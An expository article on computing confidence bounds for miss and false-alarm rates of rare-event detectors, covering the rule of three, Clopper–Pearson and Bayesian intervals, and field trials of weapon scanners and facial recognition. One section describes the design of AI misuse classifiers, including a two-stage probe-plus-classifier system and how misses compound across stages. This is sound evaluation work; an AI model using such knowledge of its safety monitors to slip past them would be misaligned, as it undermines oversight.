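# Statistical Bounds on the Error Rates of Rare-Event Detectors from Limited Trials

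## False alarms, misses and rare events

A rare-event detector searches a large number of cases for a few of a particular kind, such as a gun in a suitcase, a tumour on a scan, an intruder on a computer network, or a request for help with a nerve agent among millions of ordinary conversations with an AI system. It can miss a real case or flag a harmless one, which is called a false alarm. Testers can't check every case the detector will meet, so they run it on a limited number whose true status they know and estimate the error rates from the mistakes they count. In a small test, a detector can look better than it is by luck alone. Statisticians therefore also compute an upper bound, which is a limit on how high the true error rate could be, at a stated level of confidence. The arithmetic is mostly old and short, but the subject is hard because rare events provide very few test cases.

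### How a misuse classifier works

AI companies use detectors called classifiers to screen the traffic to their models for misuse, such as requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Each classifier is itself a trained model that takes in a prompt, or a prompt together with the response (an exchange), and outputs a score. The more the text resembles the harmful examples from the classifier's training, the higher the score. If the score passes a threshold the operator has set, the system flags the exchange and usually blocks the response.

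A lower threshold catches more real misuse but also stops more innocent questions. Axelsson (1999) describes the two extremes in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a paper about computer break-ins. A detector that flags everything catches every intrusion but raises a false alarm on every harmless event, while one that flags nothing raises no false alarms but misses every intrusion. Every usable threshold lies between these extremes, so a false-alarm rate means little without the miss rate at the same threshold, and vice versa.

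Many systems work in two stages to reduce computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built to guard its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computation and can run on every exchange. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a separate language model that needs more computation and reads the response in the context of the prompt. The system then decides whether to flag the exchange by combining the two raw scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the second classifier. In a month of running alongside the live service, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and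 the whole system flagged 0.05%, so it cleared roughly 99 in every 100 escalated exchanges.

The first stage can tolerate a relatively high false-alarm rate because, as Anthropic explains in its summary of the work, a false alarm leads to a closer check and not to a refusal. An exchange that the probe misses never reaches the second stage, so the misses of the two stages add up. If the first stage escalates 98% of real misuse and the second flags 97% of the misuse it receives, the whole system catches 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95%.

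### The error rates and their denominators

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, and 1 in 100,000 of them is misuse. Its classifier misses 5% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless exchanges. A case is a positive if it really is the event sought and a negative if it isn't, whether or not the classifier flags it. Every case therefore falls into one of four cells.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
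|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (real misuse) | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Negative (harmless) | 5,000 | 9,994,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 5,095 | 9,994,905 | 10,000,000 |

All the common measures are ratios of numbers in this table. They differ in their denominators, and most confusion about them comes from that difference.

| Measure | Definition | In the example | Names in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | missed positives ÷ all positives | 5 / 100 = 5% | false-negative rate |
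| Recall | flagged positives ÷ all positives | 95 / 100 = 95% | sensitivity, detection rate |
| False-positive rate | flagged negatives ÷ all negatives | 5,000 / 9,999,900 = 0.05% | false-alarm rate, one minus specificity |
| Precision | flagged positives ÷ all flagged cases | 95 / 5,095 = 1.9% | positive predictive value |
| Prevalence | all positives ÷ all cases | 100 / 10,000,000 = 0.001% | base rate |
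| Flag rate | all flagged cases ÷ all cases | 5,095 / 10,000,000 = 0.051% | refusal rate, where a flag means a refusal |

By everyday standards this is a very good classifier, and yet about 98 of every 100 flags it raises are wrong. The reason is that 0.05% of ten million is a far larger number than 95% of a hundred. In general,

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate),

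and when prevalence is tiny the second term on the bottom swamps the first. Better recall hardly helps. A classifier that caught all 100 positives would still have a precision of only 2%. Halving the false-positive rate nearly doubles precision, to 3.7%, but for half of the flags to be right the classifier could afford only one false alarm in about 105,000 harmless exchanges. If misuse were a hundred times more common, at 1 in 1,000, the same classifier with the same two error rates would be right in about two flags out of three.

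People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge a flag by the quality of the detector and forget how rare the event is. Axelsson (2000) gave an early example from computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagining a small installation that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them real intrusions. A false-positive rate of 0.1% then produces 100 false alarms a day against at most two true ones, a precision of about 2%. Even a detector that never misses needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two in three of its alarms to be real. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to Axelsson that people lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time, though he noted that nobody had run the experiment for intrusion detection. More than twenty years later, Erbacher (2022) found in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive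 Review in Cybersecurity* that the fallacy persisted and that the field still had no clear understanding of what counts as a low false-alarm rate.

A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the example, a flagged exchange is almost 1,900 times as likely to be misuse as one picked at random, which greatly helps an investigator who has time to read all 5,095 flagged exchanges. But the flags are a poor basis for banning 5,095 users. Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, is an even worse guide to a detector's usefulness than precision. The classifier in the example scores 99.95%, while one that never flags anything would score 99.999%.

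The difference between flag rate and false-positive rate matters when reading published figures. Cunningham and colleagues define their 0.05% as the proportion of all queries refused, which is a flag rate. Anthropic's summary gives the same number as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would be a false-positive rate. When misuse is rare, the two rates are nearly equal, and the flag rate is a rough upper bound on the false-positive rate because false alarms cannot outnumber flags. But the flag rate contains almost no information about misses. In the example, the classifier's flag rate would have been 0.050% if it had missed all 100 positives and 0.051% if it had caught them all.

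### Why harmless traffic cannot measure misses

The miss rate is calculated only from positives and the false-positive rate only from negatives, so testing one kind of case gives no information about the error rate on the other. Suppose testers run the classifier on a million exchanges that they know to be harmless and count 500 false alarms. They can then estimate the false-positive rate quite precisely, at 0.05% with a 95% upper bound of about 0.054%. But they would learn nothing about the miss rate, even if they tested another ten million harmless exchanges.

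Positives are scarce because nearly all traffic is negative. In the example, a random sample of 10,000 exchanges has about a one-in-ten chance of containing any positives, and collecting 100 of them by random sampling would require labeling around ten million exchanges. Searching the flagged exchanges is quicker, but it finds only the misuse that the classifier caught, so it cannot show how much the classifier missed. Testers therefore usually make their own positives by writing harmful requests, paying people to attack the system, or inserting known cases into live use. These positives may differ from real ones, and testers cannot find out whether they do by making more of them.

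A test set rich in positives is still the right way to measure recall. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a guide for clinicians, recommends treating sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, while the predictive values change with prevalence. It adds that in practice, features of the study and the population can shift sensitivity and specificity too. Precision measured on a test set does not carry over to live traffic. The classifier in the example has a precision of 1.9% on the traffic, but the same classifier would have a precision of 99.95% on a set that is half misuse and half harmless.

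### Trials, estimates and upper bounds

A trial is one run of the detector on a case whose true status the testers know. The case may be a prompt, an exchange, a whole conversation or a complete attack, so an error rate means little unless its unit is stated. If errors are independent across exchanges, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.05% per exchange has about a 1% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a harmless conversation of 20 exchanges. Likewise, if the miss rate is 5% per attempt, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 64% chance of getting at least one past the detector.

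Dividing errors by trials gives a point estimate, the most natural single guess at the true error rate. If a detector flags all 50 positives in a test, the point estimate of its miss rate is 0%, but 50 trials are too few to distinguish a perfect detector from one that misses 2% or even 5% of positives. A detector with a 2% miss rate will get through 50 independent trials without an error about 36% of the time, and one with a 5% miss rate will do so about 8% of the time.

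Medicine has the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining the results of drug trials, warns that observing no cases of a harm does not show that the drug doesn't cause it. It advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. An upper bound accounts for the number of patients, but not for how thoroughly the researchers looked. When n independent trials produce no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n (the rule of three), which is 6% for 50 trials and 0.6% for 500. The point estimate is 0% in both cases, so only the bound reflects the difference in sample size.

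The 95% attached to such a bound describes the rule that produced it. If a thousand teams each tested the same detector on a fresh set of 50 positives and computed a bound by the same rule, the bounds would differ by chance, but at least about 950 of them should be at or above the true miss rate. The rest would be too low, and the teams that computed them would have no way of knowing it. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) traces this idea to Jerzy Neyman, who insisted that coverage is a property of a long sequence of intervals and not of any one of them. The paper discusses two-sided intervals. An upper bound is the one-sided version, so the whole 5% risk of error is the risk that the true rate is higher than the bound.

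A 95% upper bound of 6% does not mean that the true miss rate has a 95% chance of being below 6%. The true rate is a fixed number that is either below 6% or not. To assign it a probability, an analyst needs a prior distribution, which specifies how plausible each possible rate was before the test. The resulting probability depends partly on that prior. If the analyst had strong reason to expect a poor detector, the chance of a miss rate above 6% may still be well over 5% after 50 trials without a miss.

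The bound also does not rule out every rate above it. Error rates slightly above 6% fit 50 error-free trials nearly as well as rates slightly below it, and the 95% cutoff is a convention. The bound does not predict the result of the next test either. Greenland and colleagues point out that, even in ideal conditions, when two studies of equal precision measure the same quantity, the second study's estimate falls inside the first study's 95% interval only 83% of the time.

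Experienced people make these mistakes too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and teachers of statistics. Participants often mistook a confidence interval for a range that probably contains the true value, or for a prediction of future results. The studies' questions differed too much for the reviewers to combine the results into one error rate, but they found misunderstandings in every group.

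In practice, the most common misreading may do less harm than a failure of the underlying assumptions. The long-run guarantee holds only when the statistical model is right, and Greenland and colleagues count among its assumptions how people collected the data and chose which results to report. For a detector with 50 clean trials, the 6% bound requires that the trials were independent, that the 50 positives resembled those that will occur in use, that the testers labelled them correctly, and that nobody had already tuned the detector on those cases. If the 50 positives were five attacks, each reworded ten times, the evidence may amount to little more than five trials. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, but the exact calculation it approximates gives a bound of about 45% for five clean trials, compared with about 6% for fifty.

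## Bounds from trials with few or no errors

### The rule of three

A detector with miss rate p catches any one positive with probability 1 − p, so it catches n independent positives in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the miss rate, the less likely a clean test becomes. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time, so it solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

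Taking the nth root of both sides gives the exact bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 50 clean trials, the 50th root of 0.05 is about 0.942, so the bound is 5.8%. The shortcut comes from taking logarithms of the equation instead, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and the bound is about 3/n. The same steps bound the false-positive rate if the trials are negatives.

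Hanley and Lippman-Hand introduced doctors to this rule of three in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No patient in any of the series lost a limb or died from a major blood-vessel injury, but the upper bounds on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, with the highest coming from a series of only about 25 patients. One of the reports had already called keyhole surgery the method of choice for removing an appendix. Eypasch and colleagues considered such claims premature or even irresponsible when based on single studies.

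The approximation is always slightly too high, so it errs on the side of caution. For 10 trials without errors, the rule gives 30% and the exact formula gives 26%. For 20 trials, they give 15% and 14%, and beyond about 30 trials the difference rarely matters.

Changing the confidence level changes only the multiplier, which is minus the natural logarithm of the permitted risk of error. In *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, a talk at the US standards institute NIST, Iyer (2015) lists multipliers of 2.3 for 90% confidence, 3 for 95%, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%. If fingerprint software compares 1,000 pairs of prints from different people and declares no false matches, the upper bound on its false-match rate is 0.3% at 95% confidence and 0.69% at 99.9%. Cutting the risk of a wrong bound from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000 while keeping the same bound therefore takes only 2.3 times as many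 error-free trials.

Some authors use "95%" for a different convention. Bland's *Detecting a single event* takes the upper end of a two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5% risk that the true rate is higher and raises the multiplier to about 3.7. For 100 clean trials, this gives a bound of 3.6%, compared with 3.0% for the one-sided bound. A 1% bound requires 368 clean trials under the two-sided convention and 299 under the one-sided one. Both conventions are valid, but readers comparing published bounds need to know which one each bound follows.

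### The bound when the test produces errors

Clopper and Pearson extended the method in 1934 to tests with any number of errors. If a detector makes k errors in n trials, the upper bound is the error rate at which k *or fewer* errors would happen only 5% of the time. With one error, for example, the tester solves

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05,

where the first term is the chance of no errors and the second the chance of exactly one. For k errors the left side has k + 1 terms, one for each count from 0 to k. The equation has no neat solution once k is above zero, but the answer is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, and ordinary spreadsheets can compute it. One miss in 50 trials gives an upper bound of 9.1% and two misses give 12.1%, compared with 5.8% for a clean test.

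This bound holds at least 95% of the time, whatever the true error rate is. Suppose the true rate is 4%. The bound falls below 4% only when the test produces so few errors that, at a 4% rate, the chance of that many or fewer is less than 5%. The chance of getting a bound that is too low is therefore less than 5%. This argument uses no approximation and works for every sample size. Because error counts are whole numbers, the chance of a bound that is too low is usually somewhat below 5%, so at most true rates the bound holds more than 95% of the time.

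Turning the calculation around gives the number of trials a tester needs to support a claim.

| To show at 95% confidence that the error rate is at most | With no errors | With 1 error | With 2 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

Lowering the bound on the error rate tenfold takes ten times as many trials. Allowing one error lengthens the test by 58%, and allowing a second lengthens it by another third. A tester who can make 300 positives by hand can support a claim that the miss rate is at most 1% only if the detector catches every one of them.

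### What a zero-failure test costs

A test that permits no errors needs the fewest trials to support a given claim, but many good detectors fail it. For example, testers may want to establish a miss rate of at most 1% for a detector whose true miss rate is 0.5%. Its chance of catching 299 positives in a row is 0.995^299, or about 22%, so it fails the test nearly four times out of five even though it meets the requirement.

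To have a 90% chance of passing, a detector would need a true miss rate of about 0.035%, 28 times lower than the claimed rate. Longer tests that allow some errors give good detectors a better chance of passing without making bad ones more likely to pass.

| Test for a 1% claim | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | If it is 0.5% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 trials, no errors allowed | 74% | 22% | 5% |
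| 473 trials, 1 allowed | 92% | 32% | 5% |
| 628 trials, 2 allowed | 97% | 39% | 5% |
| About 1,940 trials, 12 allowed | over 99% | 82% | 5% |

Whether the extra trials are worth it depends on how good the testers expect the detector to be. If they think it misses 1 case in 1,000, a test that allows two errors is enough. If they think it only just meets the requirement, they need thousands of trials or a less ambitious claim. A detector that fails the test may still meet the requirement. One miss in 299 trials gives an upper bound of about 1.6%, which is too high to support the 1% claim but doesn't refute it.

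Testers have to choose the plan before they see any results. Suppose they run 299 trials, get one miss, and then add 174 more trials to reach the 473 that the table requires for one error. The final count satisfies the table, but the detector has had two chances to pass. If its true miss rate is exactly 1%, it passes the original test 5.0% of the time and passes through the extension another 2.6% of the time, so the risk of wrongly passing it is 7.6%, not 5%. Repeating the whole test until a run has no misses is worse, because with five attempts on fresh cases, a detector with a 1% miss rate has a 23% chance of at least one run without a miss.

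Iyer gives a similar warning about the rule of 30, a companion to the rule of three that he credits to Doddington and colleagues (2000). Under this rule, a test that produces 30 errors gives 90% confidence that the true rate is within 30% of the observed one. The rule is meant for planning a test with 30 expected errors, which takes 3,000 trials at an error rate of 1% and 30,000 at 0.1%. Iyer points out that some readers take it to mean they should keep testing until 30 errors occur, which makes the sample size random. Under the rule of three, about 3,000 error-free trials can show that an error rate is no higher than 0.1%, but measuring a rate of 0.1% to within 30% takes ten times as many.

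Bland asks how many trials a tester needs for a good chance of seeing at least one error. If the error rate is 1 in 100, the tester needs 229 trials for a 90% chance. This calculation suits teams looking for weaknesses to fix, but certifying a detector requires the table above.

### Other intervals, and why the common one fails

Most introductory textbooks teach a different formula, the Wald interval, which is the observed error rate r plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n). If the test produces no errors, r and the standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% however many trials were run. The formula fails because it uses the observed rate to estimate that rate's own uncertainty. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), a guide for emergency doctors, warns that such approximations cannot handle zero events and are inaccurate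 when there are only a few, and it recommends the exact binomial calculation in both situations.

The Wald interval can still be unreliable when a test produces a few errors. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage of the 95% Wald interval, which is how often it contains the true rate. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials and then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because the upper end of the interval for exactly one error is about 2.96/n, which falls just below 0.5% at 592 trials. From then on, every test with exactly one error gives an interval that misses the true rate, and about 15% of tests with 592 trials produce exactly one error. Coverage recovers as n grows, reaching 94.8% at 953 trials, and then falls to 85.2% at 954, when intervals from tests with two errors also start to miss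 the true rate.

Brown and colleagues also looked at the conditions that 11 popular textbooks attach to the formula. A common one is that n times the true rate should be at least 5. Nobody can check this, since the test is meant to estimate the true rate. Even when the condition holds, coverage can be as low as 87.5% in large samples.

Three alternatives are widely used. The Wilson interval contains every rate consistent with the data. It computes the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed rate, so it keeps a sensible width at zero errors. The Agresti–Coull interval approximates the Wilson interval with simpler arithmetic. The analyst adds about two imaginary errors and two imaginary successes to the data, then uses the Wald formula. The Jeffreys interval comes from a Bayesian calculation with a prior that favours rates near 0% and 100%.

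*Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events* (McGrath and Burke, 2024) compares the Wald, Clopper–Pearson, Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals at low error rates. The two middle columns below show its results for two-sided intervals, along with Jeffreys figures from the same binomial calculation. The last two columns show each method applied as a one-sided 95% upper bound, the form that matters when claiming that a detector is good enough.

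| Method | Upper end of two-sided interval, 0 errors in 100 | Coverage of two-sided interval, true rate 1%, 100 trials | One-sided bound, 0 errors in 100 | How often the one-sided bound holds if the true rate is just above that value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% | 63.3% | 0% | almost never |
| Jeffreys | 2.5% | 98.2% | 1.9% | 85% |
| Wilson | 3.7% | 92.1% | 2.6% | 93% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 3.6% | 98.2% | 3.0% | 95% |
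| Agresti–Coull | 4.4% | 98.2% | 3.2% | 96% |

The two-sided coverage figures can mislead someone who only wants an upper bound. At a true rate of 1%, the Wilson interval fails only in tests with three or more errors, where its lower end rises above 1% and makes the detector look worse than it is. The Wald interval's failures make the detector look better than it is, mostly because 37% of such tests produce no errors and the interval then collapses to zero. Coverage also varies irregularly with sample size. McGrath and Burke found that Wilson coverage at the same 1% rate was 98.3% with 20 trials, 93.9% with 40 and 97.8% with 60.

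Statisticians disagree about which alternative is best. Brown and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" because its coverage is often well above 95%, making it longer than necessary. They recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of up to 40 and Agresti–Coull for larger ones, mainly because it is easy to teach and remember. In a later paper, *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002) found that Agresti–Coull was always the longest of the alternatives they studied.

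Several statisticians who commented on the 2001 paper objected to its priorities. Corcoran and Mehta argued that too much coverage is a much smaller fault than too little, and that simplicity should not matter now that computers do the calculations. Casella wrote more bluntly, "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" They favoured newer exact intervals, which guarantee 95% coverage as Clopper–Pearson intervals do, but are shorter. In Corcoran and Mehta's comparison with samples of 25, these intervals were only slightly longer than ones without the guarantee.

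Most of this dispute disappears for an upper bound after a test with no errors. Suppose a method gives a bound of 2% after 100 error-free trials. A detector with a true error rate of 2.1% has about a 12% chance of producing such a test, and the bound would then be wrong. By the same reasoning, no fixed rule that guarantees 95% coverage can give a bound below the exact value of 2.95%, so the Clopper–Pearson bound is no larger than necessary here. Brown and colleagues in effect accept this when they modify the Jeffreys interval by replacing its upper limit at zero errors with the exact binomial one.

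McGrath and Burke argue that precision should be judged relative to the rate itself. A margin of error of 1 percentage point is fine for a rate of 20% but useless for a rate of 0.01%. They recommend margins between 10% and 50% of the rate. Under this requirement, the four methods perform fairly similarly because all need large samples. For a rate near 1%, keeping coverage between 94% and 96% and the margin within half the rate took about 2,600 trials with Wilson and 10,000 with Clopper–Pearson. Part of that gap arises because they count coverage above 96% as a failure, which makes sense for estimating a defect rate but much less for setting a safe upper limit. They also accept that a wide interval from 100 error-free trials is adequate if the only question is whether the rate is below 10%.

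### Priors for zero-error data

A Bayesian analyst combines a prior distribution for the error rate with the test results. The prior is usually a beta distribution because updating it takes only addition. After k errors in n trials, a beta(a, b) prior becomes a beta(a + k, b + n − k) posterior, so the prior is roughly equivalent to a + b imaginary trials with a errors. The analyst can then use the posterior's 95th percentile as an upper bound, since the true error rate has a 95% probability of being below it.

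With a uniform prior, beta(1, 1), every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible before the test. A test with no errors then gives a bound of about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the rule of three. For 50 trials, the bound is 5.7% instead of 5.8%. The Jeffreys prior, beta(0.5, 0.5), gives about 1.9/n, or 3.8% for 50 trials. Analysts use both priors to represent little or no information, yet the Jeffreys bound is about a third lower.

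Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, regard this disagreement as a reason to stop using such priors for clean tests. They show that it can get much worse, because the bound after a clean test approaches zero as a and b shrink together towards zero. The prior puts more and more weight on error rates very near 0% or 100%, and the clean test rules out the upper end. They also consider such priors absurd as statements of belief. Any symmetric prior puts half its probability on rates above 50%, but hardly anyone who tests a new drug or detector thinks it is as likely as not to fail more than half the time.

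Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior that reflects existing knowledge. Their main example is a new contrast agent, a substance injected to make scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients (0.15%), and the first 167 patients given the new one have no reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's risk. An analyst who expects the two agents to be similar might choose a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, that analyst's mean falls to 0.022% and the 95% bound to 0.11%. Winkler and colleagues also tried priors of very different strengths with the same 0.15% mean, and the bound never rose above 0.4%.

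Their other argument is that a cautious bound can cause mistakes when someone uses it in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. About 1 baby in 250,000 has the disorder. If the false-positive rate were zero, the rate observed so far, she certainly had it. If the rate were at the rule-of-three bound of 0.023%, the probability that she had it was under 2%. Winkler and colleagues used a prior based on information about the test and medical advice, and estimated a false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000 and a 5.3% probability of disease. Relying on the cautious bound would therefore have made the parents less worried than the evidence justified.

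An obvious objection is that the bound depends mostly on the prior. In the contrast-agent example, the prior alone put the 95% bound at 0.75% before anyone had treated a patient, while the data alone gave a bound of 1.8%. A simpler family of priors from Jovanovic and Levy (1997) shows the effect clearly. With a beta(1, b) prior, the bound after a clean test is about 3/(n + b), so choosing b = 101 has the same effect as adding 100 clean trials to a uniform prior. Lowering the bound this way is justified if the added trials reflect real experience with similar products, but not if they reflect only the developer's optimism.

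A prior can also imply things that the analyst never intended. The beta distribution that fits the two judgements about the contrast agent has a = 0.042, and it gives roughly a two-in-three chance that the risk is below one in a million. This implication results from fitting a beta distribution to a mean and a 95% limit, and it is much of the reason the posterior mean drops so sharply after only 167 patients. If the new agent were ten times as risky as the old one, it would have about an 8% chance of causing no reactions in 167 patients, and the analyst would then report a bound about 14 times too low.

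Winkler and colleagues are right that a decision-maker needs more than one cautious number, and their screening example is hard to rebut. But an informative prior is most persuasive when the people relying on the result would have chosen a similar one. A hospital weighing treatments for its own patients can use its own judgement, but a developer who must convince a sceptical regulator is in a weaker position. The developer's safest course is to publish the trial counts and the exact bound alongside any Bayesian result, so that others can apply their own priors.

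### Counts over time

Some detectors have no natural number of negative trials. A gunshot detector monitors a street continuously, and nobody can say how many harmless sounds it has correctly ignored. Testers can still count its false alarms over a known exposure, such as 30 days. If false alarms occur independently at an average rate of λ per day, the number in T days follows a Poisson distribution with mean λT. The chance of no false alarms is e^(−λT), and setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on λ of 3.00/T. With 30 days and no false alarms, the upper bound is 0.1 false alarms a day, or one every ten days.

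When k alarms occur, the method follows Clopper and Pearson's. The tester finds the mean number of alarms at which k or fewer would occur 5% of the time, then divides it by the exposure.

| False alarms observed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide this number by the exposure | 3.00 | 4.74 | 6.30 | 7.75 | 10.51 | 16.96 |

Each number is half the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with 2(k + 1) degrees of freedom, so any statistics package can extend the row. Three false alarms in 30 days give an observed rate of one every ten days and an upper bound of 7.75/30 per day, or about one every four days.

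The same multipliers work for ordinary trials when errors are rare. Two errors in 10,000 trials give an upper bound of 6.30/10,000, or 0.063%. The exact binomial bound is the same to that precision. This is why the trial counts in the earlier table are close to 3.00, 4.74 and 6.30 divided by the target rate.

The bound holds even if the alarm rate varies, provided that one alarm does not make another more likely. If a street is noisier at weekends, for example, the bound applies to the average rate over the same mix of weekdays and weekends as in the trial. Alarms that arrive in bursts, such as 20 during one fireworks display, violate this condition and invalidate the bound, just as correlated trials invalidate the rule of three.

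### Comparing two error rates

Comparing the upper bounds for two versions of a detector does not show which version is better. If the old version has 100 trials without errors and the new one has 300, the bounds are 3% and 1%, but the difference reflects only the number of trials. Eypasch and colleagues make the same point about surgery, where a small series of operations has a higher upper limit even if the operation is no more dangerous.

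An exact test can compare the two versions without either miss rate being known. Suppose the old version misses 8 of 1,000 attacks and the new one misses 2 of a different 1,000. The test takes the total of 10 misses as fixed and calculates how they would divide between the versions if both had the same miss rate. Fixing the total removes that unknown rate from the calculation. Since both versions faced 1,000 attacks, each miss would be equally likely to belong to either one. The chance that 2 or fewer of the 10 belong to the new version is then the chance of at most 2 heads in 10 tosses of a fair coin, which is 56/1,024, or 5.5%. So a fourfold drop in the observed miss rate just fails to reach the usual 5% standard.

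The coin-toss calculation is exact for Poisson counts and very close for rare errors in a fixed number of trials. Fisher's exact test, which also accounts for each side having only 1,000 trials, gives 5.4%. If the exposures differ, the coin is biased. Suppose the old version raised 12 false alarms in 30 days and the new one raised 1 in 10 days. If their rates were equal, each alarm would have a one-in-four chance of coming from the new version. The chance of at most 1 of the 13 coming from it would be 12.7%, so the evidence for improvement is weak even though the observed rate fell from 0.4 a day to 0.1.

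A run with no errors is weak evidence of improvement when the old version also made few errors. Suppose the old version made k errors and the new one makes none in a test of the same length. If their error rates are equal, the chance that all k errors come from the old version is (1/2)^k, which is 6.3% for four errors and 3.1% for five. If the old version made only three errors, a test of the same size therefore can't show that any successor is better.

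A developer can also use the test to bound the ratio of the two miss rates. In the example with 8 and 2 misses, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the new version's share of the misses is 50.7%. Dividing 50.7 by the remaining 49.3 gives 1.03, so at 95% confidence the new version's miss rate is at most 1.03 times the old one's. The observed ratio was 0.25, but because the bound is slightly above 1, the data do not quite rule out that the new version is no better.

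Because the counts are so small, the choice of method can change the conclusion. Some statisticians, including Agresti and Coull in their comment on the 2001 paper by Brown and colleagues, prefer the mid-P correction, which counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. In the example, this lowers 5.5% to 3.3%, which passes the 5% standard. The correction makes the test less cautious on average but loses the guarantee, so a developer should choose between the two methods before seeing the results.

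Running both versions on the same cases is often better. The test then uses only the cases on which the versions disagree, since cases that both catch or both miss don't show which is better. Suppose the old version misses 8 of 1,000 attacks, and the new one misses 2 of the same 1,000, both of which the old one also missed. The versions disagree on 6 cases, and the new one is right on all 6. If the versions were equally good, the chance of the new one being right on all 6 would be (1/2)^6, or 1.6%. The miss counts are the same as before, but the evidence for improvement is much stronger because both versions were tested on the same attacks.

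## Field trials of weapon, radiation, face and behaviour screening

The bounds in the previous section require testers to know the true status of each case. Testers have this information on a workbench, but at a subway entrance or an airport checkpoint they don't know who is carrying a gun. The design of a field trial determines which of the two error rates it can bound.

### Weapon scanners in the New York subway

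New York police tested weapon scanners made by Evolv in the subway for 30 days in 2024. The pilot began at Fulton Street station on 27 July and moved between stations, according to City Limits. The police department announced the results in a four-sentence statement. Officers carried out 2,749 scans at 20 stations and counted 118 false alarms, a rate of 4.29%, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. They also recovered 12 knives and no guns, CBS News reported.

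The pilot's false-alarm rate was 4.29%, and the exact 95% upper bound is 5.0% for similar riders and stations. Excluding the 12 knife carriers from the denominator raises the rate only to 4.31%. If every knife was found through an alarm, about 9% of the alarms were correct.

The pilot puts no bound on the miss rate for guns, because the police knew of no guns that went through the scanners. If no rider carried a gun, a scanner that could not detect guns would have produced the same results.

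The 2,749 scans found no guns, which puts an upper bound of 0.11%, or about 1 in 920, on the share of scans that turn up a gun. That share equals the share of riders carrying a gun multiplied by the scanner's recall. At most 1 rider in 920 was carrying a gun if the scanners catch every gun, but it could have been as many as 1 in 92 if they catch one in ten. The pilot's results are consistent with either case, and these limits apply only to riders who agreed to a scan. The police did not say how many refused, and people with guns had the most reason to refuse.

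Mayor Eric Adams called the pilot "very impressive", as ArcaMax reported, while the Legal Aid Society's *Subway Scanners Found Zero Guns* called it "objectively a failure". Finding no guns supports neither verdict. The false alarms, about ten for every knife found, better support the Legal Aid Society's criticism.

Having plain-clothes officers carry test guns through the scanners would have filled the gap. If they had done so 59 times without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate would have been 5%, at least for guns carried the way the officers carried them. The pilot averaged about 91 scans a day, so this would have added less than a day's work.

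### Volunteers in the crowd

Live facial recognition compares faces from a street camera with a watchlist of wanted people and alerts officers to a match. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports a seeded trial of the NeoFace software used by the police in London and South Wales. Mansfield works for the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute. On five days in 2022, 405 volunteers, mostly extras from acting agencies and the rest police cadets, walked past the cameras during real police operations. They made about 4,000 passes among an estimated 132,000 members of the public. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge after every pass to record who had gone by and when.

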